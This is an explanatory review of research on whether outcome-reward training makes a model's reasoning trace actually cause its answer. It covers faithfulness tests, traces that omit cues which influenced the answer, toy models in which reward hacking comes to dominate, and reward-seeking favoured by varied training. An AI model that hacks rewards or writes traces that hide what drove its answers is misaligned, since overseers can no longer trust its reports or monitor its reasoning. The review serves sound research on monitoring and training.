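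Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether the answer is independent of the question given the trace, as in the chain. The experimenters delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. Because SR measures what another model can get from the trace, a complete derivation can have an SR of 1 even if the model that wrote it ignored it when answering.

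In the 40-task experiment of Yu and colleagues, which used the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. In an extreme case, a Llama model of similar size learned to write the placeholder text from its instructions, "reasoning process here", as its trace for a number puzzle called futoshiki.

The trace does seem to have helped little on tasks with low scores. Compared with training the model to answer directly, writing a trace lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average on tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, and raised it by about 18 points on the other tasks.

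Outcome training did not lower CIR on the other 21 tasks. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Tasks with high CIR before training also tended to have high CIR afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.40), and the tendency was stronger for SR (0.62).

Two changes to the training raised both measures. The first was to show the model some good traces beforehand. For eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, the experimenters collected traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained the small model to imitate the traces but not the final answers. Then they ran the usual outcome training. These are approximate values at the end:

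| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Just two examples made a difference. But the models that saw more expert traces also became more accurate, at roughly 50–63% compared with 30% for models that saw none, so this isn't a clean case of one reward being compatible with two mechanisms.

Yu and colleagues also added CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Both measures rose, even when the reward included only one of them, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. If the measures can be trusted, the two kinds of training produced models that earned similar outcome rewards but depended on their traces to different degrees. That would be direct evidence that the outcome reward doesn't identify the trace's role.

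### What truncation can and cannot show

Whether CIR can be trusted depends on how the model responds when its trace is cut short. A low CIR shows that the model could have given the same answer with less of the trace, but not that the trace had no effect. For example, a model might copy the bit in the trace if there is one, and otherwise copy the bit in the question. If copying is exact, deleting the trace makes the model answer from the question instead, which gives the same answer, so CIR is 0. But forcing a wrong trace makes every answer wrong, because the model follows the trace whenever it has one.

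A high CIR may overstate how much a model depends on its reasoning. Cutting a trace off in the middle leaves the model with text unlike anything it normally sees, and that alone may change its answer. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning changed the models' behaviour, so raw counts of changed answers substantially overstated this dependence. The content of the reasoning still had a modest but statistically reliable effect when compared with neutral filler text, a control that CIR does not include.

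The position of the answer also affects the score from an older truncation test, which checks whether the final answer changes. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted one answer-revealing sentence at different points in otherwise unchanged traces, and the score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68.

These weaknesses become more serious when CIR is part of the reward, since the model can then learn to exploit them. *CRoS* reports that adding CIR to the reward for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model reduced the average trace to 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for outcome training alone. Only 31% of the steps were informative, compared with 52%. Such traces probably score high on CIR because, when a short trace contains little and the model partly guesses, cutting the trace at any point makes its original answer less probable. Accuracy on unseen tasks was also lower, at 34.2% compared with 41.8%.

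This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that traces trained with the extra rewards contained more concrete steps and calculations. The experiments used different models and tasks, and *CRoS* trained on only two puzzles in its main experiment, so it isn't clear which result is typical. But the conflict means that a higher CIR after training on CIR is weak evidence that the model has come to reason in its trace. The improvement in SR is somewhat better evidence when only CIR was in the reward.

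*CRoS* proposes shuffling the steps of a trace instead of deleting them, and rewarding traces whose answer becomes less probable when the steps are out of order. Shuffling keeps the information in each step. However, a frozen copy of the model from before training computes the probabilities, so the score doesn't directly measure how the trained model uses its trace. A trace that lists independent facts could also be essential to the answer but earn little reward, because the order of the facts doesn't matter.

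### Replacing the trace

Replacing a model's real steps with wrong ones is the closest equivalent to forcing a wrong trace in the one-bit example. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, did this with older models by replacing the numbers in a trace with random digits while keeping the question fixed. They also kept the trace fixed and added a misleading remark to the instructions, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

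GPT-3.5 Turbo appears to fit different graphs on different tasks. On grade-school word problems, wrong traces cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8% and the misleading remark had no significant effect, which looks like the chain. On addition, wrong traces lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, but the remark lowered it to 22.8%, which looks like the fork. So it may not make sense to ask which graph a model has in general.

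A wrong answer after a wrong trace is good evidence that the model used the trace. A right answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the trace, or may have used it and corrected the mistake.

In a follow-up, *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) applied these tests to models trained with outcome rewards and came to a more favourable conclusion than Yu and colleagues did. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fit the chain on one of six tasks before outcome training and on four afterwards.

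This result is best read narrowly. The average effect of replacing the trace hardly changed (from 61.2% of the largest possible effect to 58.7%), so the model didn't come to depend more on its trace. The main change was in the effect of the misleading remark, and the classification depends on whether that effect is statistically significant. On one logic test, the classification changed from "two routes" to "chain" when that effect fell from just 3.1% to 1.9%. The test also covers only one kind of direct influence. A model can ignore a remark about the answer and still work out the answer from the question without using its trace.

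Fu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long stretch of thinking, then a shorter solution, then the answer. On three-digit multiplication, corrupting the solution cut accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, while corrupting the thinking left it at 98.8%. The solution could still depend entirely on the thinking, because the experimenters held the solution fixed when they changed the thinking. In a chain thinking → solution → answer, fixing the solution blocks the path from the thinking to the answer, so d-separation predicts this result.

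*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that traces sometimes became more informative to a monitor during outcome training, depending heavily on how varied the training data was. The paper attributes the gains mainly to more predictable outputs and more attention to the prompt, not to a stronger causal role for the trace. This fits Fu and colleagues' results, in which the trace's own effect stayed about the same.

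### Whether traces admit the cues that models use

Another way to test a trace is to plant a cue in the question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates that the answer is 32". If the model switches its answer to 32, the experimenter checks the trace for a statement that the cue influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used this test on reasoning models and found that traces often left out cues that had changed the answer. They reported that outcome training at first made such statements more common, but that the increase levelled off while traces still left out many of the cues the models used.

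Later work hasn't consistently found even the early improvement. *CRoS* tested four of the same types of cue on 27 sets of puzzles. The Gemma model acknowledged the cue in 20.2% of the relevant cases before outcome training and 18.8% after it. The rate fell for three types of cue but rose from 11.1% to 16.0% for answers hidden in the question's metadata. Jia, Benton and Easley trained models on tasks that offered a shortcut, such as arithmetic questions with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. They found that ordinary outcome training could increase the reward while the models still disclosed too little about the shortcut in their traces.

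These rates depend heavily on the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of reasoning models and found an overall admission rate of 69.7% with one automatic classifier and 82.6% with another. For cues that appealed to the user's opinion, the two classifiers differed by 43 percentage points. The fall from 20.2% to 18.8% in *CRoS* is small by comparison, although *CRoS* used the same judge before and after training. It seems safest to conclude that outcome training doesn't reliably make models admit their cues, and to leave open whether it makes them slightly more or less likely to do so.

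Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace can pass on the influence of a cue without mentioning it. For instance, the professor's remark might lead the model to list only the arguments for the professor's answer, and the list might then produce that answer. The cue would act through the trace, as in the chain graph, but a monitor that looks for the word "professor" would find nothing.

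They tested this by splitting the effect of a cue in two. Let p(question, trace) be the probability of the cued answer:

- direct effect = p(question with cue, old trace) − p(question without cue, old trace)
- indirect effect = p(question without cue, new trace) − p(question without cue, old trace)

The model wrote the old trace without the cue and the new trace with it. For the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the new traces never mentioned the cue. The direct effect was often about as large, so much of the cue's influence bypassed the trace. The automatic judge missed about two thirds of the admissions, which is a weakness, but the conclusions of some of the other tests held when repeated on traces with no wording from the cue.

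Tests of whether a model admits using a cue can therefore disagree with tests of whether its answer depends on its trace. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on questions where a cue had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B admitted the cue 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 admitted it 54.3% of the time. But Qwen3-8B's answers changed less than the other model's when the experimenters hid the trace from the part of the computation that produces the answer. They treat this as a fault in the hiding test, because a measure of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token ranked the models the other way. Qwen3-8B could also have been more open about the cue while needing its trace less.

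## Which mechanism training picks when several earn the same reward

A defender of outcome rewards can accept that many mechanisms earn full reward and still expect training to produce a particular one. Training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some solutions much more easily than others. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias because it isn't part of the training objective. If the bias is strong enough, training could reliably produce the same mechanism.

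### How an update spreads a strategy

Reasoning models usually learn by policy gradient methods, the family that includes R1-Zero's algorithm. Suppose the model answers question x by writing the tokens w₁ to w_T, which include both the trace and the answer. The update to the weights θ is then proportional to

(r − b) · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

Here r is the attempt's reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for the question. Each term in the sum points in the direction that makes one token more likely. Since r − b multiplies every term, a right answer also reinforces the mistakes and habits of style in its trace. Training reinforces a habit about as much as it discourages it if the habit is equally common in right and wrong attempts, but a habit that belongs to one successful strategy tends to become more common as that strategy does.

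The AI safety group Geodesic built a toy model of which strategy spreads. Its model makes a single choice among a few strategies. Strategy k has a preference score θ_k, and the model picks it with probability p_k = exp(θ_k) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ). The average update is

change in θ_k ∝ p_k · (r_k − r̄),

where r_k is the strategy's average reward and r̄ is the average over all attempts. A strategy gains more if the model tries it often and if it does much better than average.

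Suppose a model derives the answer to a sum in 20% of its attempts, recalls it in 10% and fails in the other 70%. Deriving and recalling always give the right answer, so the average reward is 0.3.

| Strategy | Starting share | Reward | Push on the preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | 20% | 1 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Recall | 10% | 1 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| Fail | 70% | 0 | 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 |

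Training reinforces deriving twice as strongly as recalling, although the two are equally good. By the time failures have fallen to 1% of attempts, deriving makes up about 92.5% and recalling 6.5%. If the starting shares were swapped, recalling would end up at about 92.5%. Geodesic proves that in this model the more common of two equally good strategies keeps growing relative to the other, as long as some worse strategy remains.

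This result depends on how the model stores its choices. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy-gradient methods follow the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which the change in p_k itself is proportional to p_k · (r_k − r̄). Under that rule, deriving stays exactly twice as common as recalling, and the shares end at 66% and 33%. The same happens on average if one set of weights determines whether the model solves the problem and a separate set determines how. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing the reward, the starting shares, and how reinforcing one strategy affects the others. The last of these is hard to work out for a large network.

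Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates the average update from a limited number of attempts. Geodesic simulated many runs that started with equal shares of two equally good strategies. Some runs ended with mostly one strategy, and some with mostly the other. The final shares varied more when each update used fewer attempts and changed the scores by more.

### When one strategy works better

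The strategy that earns more reward doesn't necessarily spread fastest early in training. In another of Geodesic's examples, the model can solve only 80% of tasks properly, but it can always get the reward with a hack that skips the task. Say it starts with 30% proper attempts, 5% hacks and 65% failures. The average reward is 0.29, so the push is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.29) = 0.153 for proper attempts and only 0.05 × (1 − 0.29) = 0.036 for hacks, and proper attempts spread faster at first.

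Later this reverses. When the model makes 95% proper attempts and 5% hacks, the average reward is 0.81, which is more than proper attempts earn, so training shifts the model away from proper attempts and toward hacks.

With only those two strategies left, the time hacks take to reach half of all attempts is inversely proportional to the difference in success rates. Hacks also take about eight times as long to get there if they start at 1% of attempts as they do from 10%. Starting with a low share of hacks can therefore keep hacking rare for a whole training run, but in this model hacking always becomes dominant eventually.

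Success rates also change with practice. Suppose a model derives answers in half of its attempts and follows a surface pattern in the other half. Deriving works 40% of the time and the pattern works 60% of the time, so deriving becomes rarer at first. If practice could raise its success rate to 95%, deriving could still become the main method, but only if it improved before the model almost stopped trying it. When the model derives answers in 1% of attempts, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a derivation. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward is applied to.

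The same reasoning applies to computations that an observer can't see. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that a pattern of computation will spread to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected, and that its starting likelihood also affects the result. Geodesic simulated this with two motivations that produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two had identical training curves, so someone who watched the reward throughout training could not have told which runs would generalise well.

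Geodesic acknowledges that its simulations are not evidence that large models behave this way. But it cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built artificial starting models with known mixtures of behaviour and found that reinforcement learning could produce similar dynamics.

### Following a chain or wandering along it

Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out which mechanism training selects on the graph task mentioned earlier. Each question lists the arrows of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point. The right answer is the last point of the chain that contains the starting point.

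Suppose the chains are 7 → 2 → 5 → 1 and 3 → 8 → 6 → 4. If the starting point is 2, the answer is 1. The model writes one point after another and stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one. Guessing between the two ends earns 0.5 on average.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't reliably do this in one step if the chains are long enough. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove this under the conjectures about circuits mentioned earlier. They show that a circuit for the task could also combine long sequences of reshufflings of five objects, which those conjectures imply is too much for a fixed number of layers. So for any number of layers, there are questions on which the average reward for immediate answers stays below 1 by a fixed margin. The same is true if the model can write only a fixed number of steps, however long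 the chains are.

If the model can write as many steps as it needs, a single layer is enough. There are at least two ways to do it:

- **Direct traversal:** the model attends to the arrow that leaves the current point and writes the point it leads to. From 2, it writes 5 and then 1.
- **Wandering:** the model usually steps backwards, sometimes steps forwards and almost never jumps to the other chain. It eventually reaches the right end by chance.

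Suppose the wandering model steps back nine times out of ten, except at the first point, where it can only go forwards. It then needs 200 steps on average to get from 2 to 1, while the direct model needs two. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that some wandering models have arbitrarily long traces and a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

### What training needs to find the direct route

The theorems about training concern a transformer with one layer and linear attention, which leaves out the usual step of rescaling the attention weights to add up to 1. They also assume that:

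- The model writes only points, and never the same point twice in a row.
- Before reinforcement learning, it is somewhat more likely to step forwards than backwards, and has a substantial chance of jumping to the other chain.
- Training follows the exact average gradient, in infinitely small steps.
- Only the attention weights change. The other weights are fixed so that each arrow promotes the two points it connects.
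- The model starts out treating all points alike.

Given the last assumption, and because the points play symmetrical roles in the data, the model continues to treat them alike throughout training. It therefore has only three numbers to learn: its attention to the arrow leaving the current point, to the arrow arriving at that point, and to all other arrows.

The positive theorem requires a share c of the training questions to start within some fixed number of steps of the end, and the rest to start at least some fixed fraction of the chain away. After a training time of order n² / (cε²), where n is the length of each chain, each step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting point, including those further from the end than any in training. Because the guarantee is for single steps, errors can add up. With ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees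 about an 82% probability that a 20-step trace is entirely direct.

The negative theorem covers training in which every question starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end. The model then hardly changes for an exponentially long time. The probabilities of its traces stay within a total distance of ε from their initial values for all training times up to ε² · exp(κn), where κ is a positive constant.

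Both results depend on what happens when the model jumps to a distant point. Such a jump is equally likely to lead to either end, so the rest of the attempt becomes a coin flip. If h is the probability of at least one such jump, then

probability of the right end = (1 − h) × (probability of the right end if there is no jump) + h / 2.

Suppose that 20% of steps are jumps and the rest go forwards. From one step before the end, the model succeeds 90% of the time, and reducing jumps to 19% raises this by half a percentage point. From 50 steps away, almost every attempt includes a jump, so success is barely above 50%, and the same reduction raises it by only about 0.0006 percentage points, which is about 800 times less. Easy questions therefore provide a usable signal for a skill that the hard questions also need.

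This also explains why training selects the direct route. Each backward step lengthens the trace and adds more chances to jump, so wandering earns less reward than walking straight while jumps are common. The two strategies earn the same reward only once jumps are negligible. In this task, the reward helps select the mechanism during training, although it hardly distinguishes the two finished solutions.

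A model that already wandered without jumping would earn nearly full reward, so training would have little left to improve. The assumption that jumps are initially common rules out this case. Ran-Milo and colleagues consider it necessary because the model could otherwise start near one of the solutions, leaving nothing for training to select.

They also tested small models without most of the simplifying assumptions, using sampled attempts and training all the weights from a small random start. With a range of easy and hard questions, these models usually learned direct traversal:

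| Points in each chain | Correct answers | Direct traversals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

In another test with 12-point chains, the model trained only on questions that needed at most four steps. It then solved every test question by direct traversal, including those that needed 11 steps.

### Easy questions and larger models

Ran-Milo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same small model Yu and colleagues used. The questions were systems of equations in which one variable could depend on several others. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. They repeated the experiment with a model that had first been trained on written solutions to easier problems of the same kind.

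| Starting model and test difficulty | Trained on the test difficulty only | Trained on a mixture up to the test difficulty | Trained on a mixture of easier questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 15 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% (up to 10) |
| Model trained on written solutions, 20 | 43.15% | 84.77% | 78.68% (up to 17) |

The models did much better on hard questions after training on a mixture of difficulty levels, even when the mixture included no questions that hard. Variety alone doesn't explain the improvement, because including easy questions still helped substantially in a control experiment that kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest questions and the amount of training the same. But training only on very easy questions also failed to produce good results on hard ones.

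These experiments support including easy questions, as the theorem implies. They don't test the exponential waiting time it predicts, because each experiment uses only one test difficulty per model.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested which procedure the model used by giving it a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. Suppose the model must find c, given that c = b + 4, a = 3 and b = 2a. The natural procedure is to trace the chain back from c to b to a, and then calculate a = 3, b = 6 and c = 10. A language model labeled 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as following this procedure.

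This is good evidence about what the model writes when it succeeds. How much it shows about the effect of the reward training depends on how often correct solutions followed the procedure before that training. An ordinary instruction-tuned model has already been trained on many worked solutions and might well lay out its work this way without any further training.

The traces are also weaker evidence about the mechanism in Qwen than in the single-layer model. Under the theorem's assumptions, the single-layer model chooses its next point using only the current point and the list of arrows. The last written point is its only record of how far it has got, so the trace shows how the computation proceeds. Qwen has many layers and can attend to everything it has written. It could work out several values before writing any of them, or write b = 6 without using that text to calculate c.

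An experimenter could test this by altering the trace, as Bao and colleagues did. For example, the experimenter could change b = 6 to b = 7 and check whether the model then answers 11. This test still would not show how the model carries out each addition.

### Training on many tasks at once

Training runs for large models include many kinds of task, so a strategy can spread because it helps a little in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure such effects. Its mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It aims to find the training pressures that make harmful traits spread, so that developers can address them. The researchers tested the framework on different training pipelines and models.

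The Price equation, an older result from evolutionary biology, is a good example of how one can decompose a change in a trait. Let z be 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the others, and let w measure how strongly selection favours an attempt. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w · Δz] / w̄,

where w̄ is the average of w and E[·] means an average over attempts. The first term is selection, which is positive if attempts with the trait do better. The second is transmission, which covers changes in the trait as it is passed on.

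Suppose a model hacks in 5% of its attempts, and hacks earn a reward of 1 while proper work earns 0.8. If training copied attempts in proportion to their reward, selection would add 1.2 percentage points to the share of hacks. If 2% of the copies of proper attempts also turned into hacks, perhaps because the model had learned to hack on a different task, transmission would add another 1.9 points, bringing the share to about 8%. Someone who saw only the rise from 5% to 8% could not tell how much each process had contributed. The distinction matters because removing the reward for hacks on this task would not stop the model from learning to hack elsewhere.

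*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* points out that the Price equation divides a change into two parts but doesn't predict the size of either. Predicting them requires further assumptions about how strategies succeed, improve and carry over between tasks.

Trait Selection Decomposition leads to the prediction that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour based on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

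### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

An earlier toy model from Apollo, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. It divides attempts into those that reason about the reward and those that rely on skills specific to one environment. It then follows three kinds of quantity:

- how often the model uses each approach
- how successful each approach is, and how fast it improves with practice
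- how much practice in one environment helps in another

In a single environment, training can favor reward-seeking over the local skill if reward-seeking works better from the start and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also favor reward-seeking that starts with no advantage but improves much faster.

More environments can tip the balance if reward-seeking transfers better than local skills. Suppose a training run has 1,000 attempts in total, divided equally among the environments. Local skills don't transfer at all, while an attempt at reward-seeking in one environment is worth 5% of an attempt in every other. For simplicity, compare what each approach would gain if it got all the attempts:

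| Environments | Practice per environment, local skill | Practice per environment, reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 145 |
| 100 | 10 | about 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 51 |

With 1,000 environments, each local skill gets almost no practice, but reward-seeking still gets the equivalent of about 51 attempts in each. In *Physics of RL*, a varied enough training run can therefore end in reward-seeking even if reward-seeking was very rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments this takes, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

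The result also held in simulations where the environments differed and skills transferred more between similar ones. But it required reward-seeking to be the more successful approach on average and to transfer at least as well as local skills. The model also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a reward-seeker do the task, which the post's author thinks is probably unrealistic. The author warns against taking the details of the model too seriously.

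Readers of the post raised two further problems. First, reasoning about the grader may have a downside that the toy model leaves out. If it only adds to local skills that the trained model needs anyway, improving those skills directly might be an easier way to earn more reward. Second, arithmetic also generalises well across tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied tasks could favour honest general skills for the same reason that they favour reasoning about the grader. The toy model explains how a general strategy can beat many local ones, but which general strategy wins depends on numbers that someone would have to measure. The evidence from trained models is mixed so far. Højmark and colleagues reported an effect that vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find in the open model Olmo 3.

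### What has to stay the same for training to pick the same mechanism

In Basse and Bojinov's terms, an implicit bias makes identification easier by reducing the set of hypotheses. One has to consider only the mechanisms that earn full reward and that a particular kind of training can reach. Besides the reward, this smaller set depends on the architecture, the starting model, the training questions and the update rule, and sometimes on chance.

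Some results depend much more on the exact starting model than others. In the positive theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues, training reaches direct traversal from any starting model that prefers forward steps and jumps often enough. In Geodesic's example with equal rewards, a small change in the starting shares can reverse which strategy dominates. Neither result establishes how much a large language model's starting point could vary without changing the outcome, although the experiments of Yu and colleagues with expert traces suggest that the starting model can matter a lot there too.

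One way to find those limits would be to repeat training with the same reward but different random seeds, starting models and mixtures of questions, then compare the resulting mechanisms using interventions or questions that should produce different results for different mechanisms. If all the runs ended at the same mechanism, that would be good evidence that training selects it under those conditions. It would be weaker evidence about a model with a different architecture or pretraining, even with the same reward.

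## When varied environments single out the causes of the right answer

Changing the mixture of training questions can change which mechanism training produces. Variation between environments can also help a statistician distinguish the features of a question that cause its right answer from those that are merely correlated with it. Invariant causal prediction, a method proposed by Peters and colleagues, does this with a guarantee on its errors.

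### A cause and a shortcut

Suppose each training question describes a patient and asks whether a laboratory test came back positive. There are three variables:

- **X** is whether the patient has the infection. Half of the patients do.
- **Y** is the right answer, which is the test result. It matches X 90% of the time.
- **Z** is whether the description is long. The people who wrote the questions knew the results and tended to write more about patients who had tested positive.

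In the causal graph X → Y → Z, the infection (X) is a cause of the right answer (Y). The length of the description (Z) is a shortcut because it is an effect of the right answer.

In environment A, Z matches the right answer 95% of the time. In environment B, the writers filled in a template, so Z matches only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The test works equally well in both environments.

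If training uses only environment A, a model that answers according to the length of the description earns an average reward of 0.95, and one that answers according to the infection earns 0.90. In the earlier examples, the shortcut and the proper method earned the same reward. Here the two policies give different answers to 14% of the questions, and the reward easily distinguishes them, but the shortcut earns more. Adding more questions from environment A would not change that.

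### Testing every set of variables

Invariant causal prediction assumes that, for some set of variables S*, the distribution of Y given S* is the same in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set as long as no environment changes how Y comes about. Patients, writers and infection rates may differ between environments, but every laboratory has to use an equally accurate test.

The method has four steps:

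1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 5%.
2. For every set of variables, including the empty set, test whether the distribution of Y given those variables is the same in all environments.
3. Keep the sets that the test doesn't reject.
4. Report only the variables that belong to every set kept, which is the intersection of those sets.

With environments A and B and plenty of data, the four possible sets give these results:

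- **Empty set:** half of the results are positive in both environments, so it passes.
- **{X}:** 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others test positive in both environments, so it passes.
- **{Z}:** 95% of patients with long descriptions test positive in A and 50% in B, so it fails.
- **{X, Z}:** an infected patient with a short description has a 32% chance of a positive result in A and a 90% chance in B, so it fails.

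The sets that pass are the empty set and {X}. They have no variable in common, so the method reports no causes at all.

This caution is what makes the error guarantee possible. If Ŝ is the reported set, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

If S* passes its test, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection can't contain anything outside S*. A valid test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, however many other sets are tested, so there is no need to correct for running many tests.

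The guarantee limits false reports, but Bühlmann (2018) points out in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that it doesn't cover how many true causes the method will find. Li and Goeman (2026) show in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* that the method reports a variable only if the test rejects every set that leaves it out. In one of their simulations, eight of ten variables were causes, but the method reported only one of them at an error rate of 20%. From a less strict analysis of the same tests, one could also conclude with 80% confidence that at least three of four particular variables were causes, but not which ones.

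The search also takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. With 30 candidate variables there are more than a billion sets, although an analyst can sometimes finish without testing them all by stopping early or discarding unpromising variables first.

### Varying the shortcut and varying the cause

The empty set passed because infections were equally common in A and B. Varying the shortcut was enough to rule out Z but not to show that X was a cause.

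Environment C is a clinic where 80% of patients have the infection and the description length again matches the result 95% of the time. Adding it makes the empty set fail, because 74% of results there are positive (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), compared with 50% elsewhere.

| Set | A and B (only the shortcut varies) | A and C (only the cause varies) | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | passes | fails | fails |
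| {X} | passes | passes | passes |
| {Z} | fails | fails | fails |
| {X, Z} | fails | passes | fails |
| Reported causes | none | X | X |

Varying the cause alone is enough for the method to return X. But {X, Z} also passes then, because the accuracy of the test and the habits of the writers are the same in A and C. A learner that chose the most accurate stable predictor instead of taking the intersection would use both variables. It would follow the description length whenever the two conflicted and be right 95% of the time, until it was given questions like those in B.

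Patel (2026) proves a general version of this in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, using two separate conditions. "Descendant activation" means that every set containing an effect of Y fails in at least one comparison between environments. "Parent activation" means the same for every set that omits a direct cause of Y. A and B meet only the first condition, and A and C meet only the second. If both conditions hold, and no environment changes how Y comes about, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects.

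Even then, several sets can pass. If the questions also give each patient's name, and the name is unrelated to the result, {X, name} passes too. The direct causes are the smallest set that passes.

Peters and colleagues worked out which interventions are enough to recover all the direct causes. For linear models with Gaussian noise, any one of these will do:

- For each variable other than Y, there is an environment that sets only that variable, to something other than its usual average.
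- For each variable other than Y, there is an environment that changes only that variable's noise.
- One additional environment changes the noise of all the variables other than Y at once, by random amounts.

Intervening on a single direct cause of Y can be enough to identify all the direct causes, if that cause depends directly on all the others. This fails only for unlucky choices of the coefficients. Intervening on effects of Y only rules out those effects.

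Interventions need to change a variable's average because the effects of causes can cancel. Suppose Y is the sum of two causes and some noise, and the second cause equals an independent term minus the first cause, where the term has the same distribution as the first cause. Setting either cause to zero, its usual average, leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set therefore passes in all three environments, and the method identifies neither cause even though the experimenter has intervened on both.

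An analyst who has only one data set can create environments by splitting it, but the split must not depend on Y or its effects. Splitting environment A by publisher would be fine if the publisher had no influence on the test results except through X. Splitting it by description length would lead the statistical test to reject {X}, the true cause, because among infected patients, 99% of those with long descriptions test positive, compared with 32% of those with short ones.

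The guarantee also requires a test whose actual error rate matches its target. Patel tried two natural test designs for general, non-linear relations. Both had a target error rate of 5%, but their actual rates were 49.3% and 100%.

### Averaging reward over the same environments

A model trained on several environments at once gets the average reward

J = Σₑ wₑ · Jₑ,

where wₑ is environment e's share of the training questions and Jₑ is the model's average reward there. Nothing in this formula checks whether a relation is stable. R1-Zero's practice of rescaling rewards within each group of attempts changes how much each question counts, but it doesn't add such a check.

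To see the difference, consider one more environment, D, in which the writers' habit is only slightly weaker than in A and Z matches the answer 93% of the time. With equal shares, the average rewards are:

| Policy | A and B (Z matches 95% and 50%) | A and D (Z matches 95% and 93%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the infection, X | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Follow the description length, Z | 0.725 | 0.94 |
| Recognise the environment and use the better cue in each | 0.925 | 0.94 |

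A model that can't tell A from B earns more reward by following the infection, so reward maximisation and invariance both favour X. But if more than 8/9 of the questions came from A, following the description length would earn more. The invariance test checks only whether the relation differs between A and B, so the shares of questions from A and B affect only how much data the test has.

The relation between Z and the answer still changes between A and D, and about 2,200 questions from each environment would give a standard test an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. With enough data, invariant causal prediction therefore rejects Z, but the average reward is higher for Z however the developer mixes the two environments. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) prove a related result for statistical inference in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*. They show that pooling data while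 ignoring differences between environments can systematically favour variables outside the stable mechanism.

A developer could fix this by adding questions from B. Once they make up more than 1/11 of the training questions, with the rest split equally between A and D, following the infection earns more than following the length. The fix works only if the model can't recognise the environment. If it can tell template questions from the others, perhaps by their wording, it can use the infection there and the shortcut everywhere else. In A and B that policy earns 0.925, more than the 0.90 for following the infection throughout.

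Training on the worst environment instead of the average favors the causal predictor only if the environments include one in which the habit disappears or reverses. In A and D, the worst result from following the length is 0.93, which still beats the causal predictor's 0.90. Bühlmann shows that, in a linear model, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case squared error over all environments that leave the mechanism for Y unchanged, but these include environments that nobody has observed.

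The reward record is also limited if it omits which environment each question came from. Peters and colleagues note that merging environments can only reduce the set of causes that the method identifies. If all the environments are merged into one, there are none left to compare, and the method identifies no causes.

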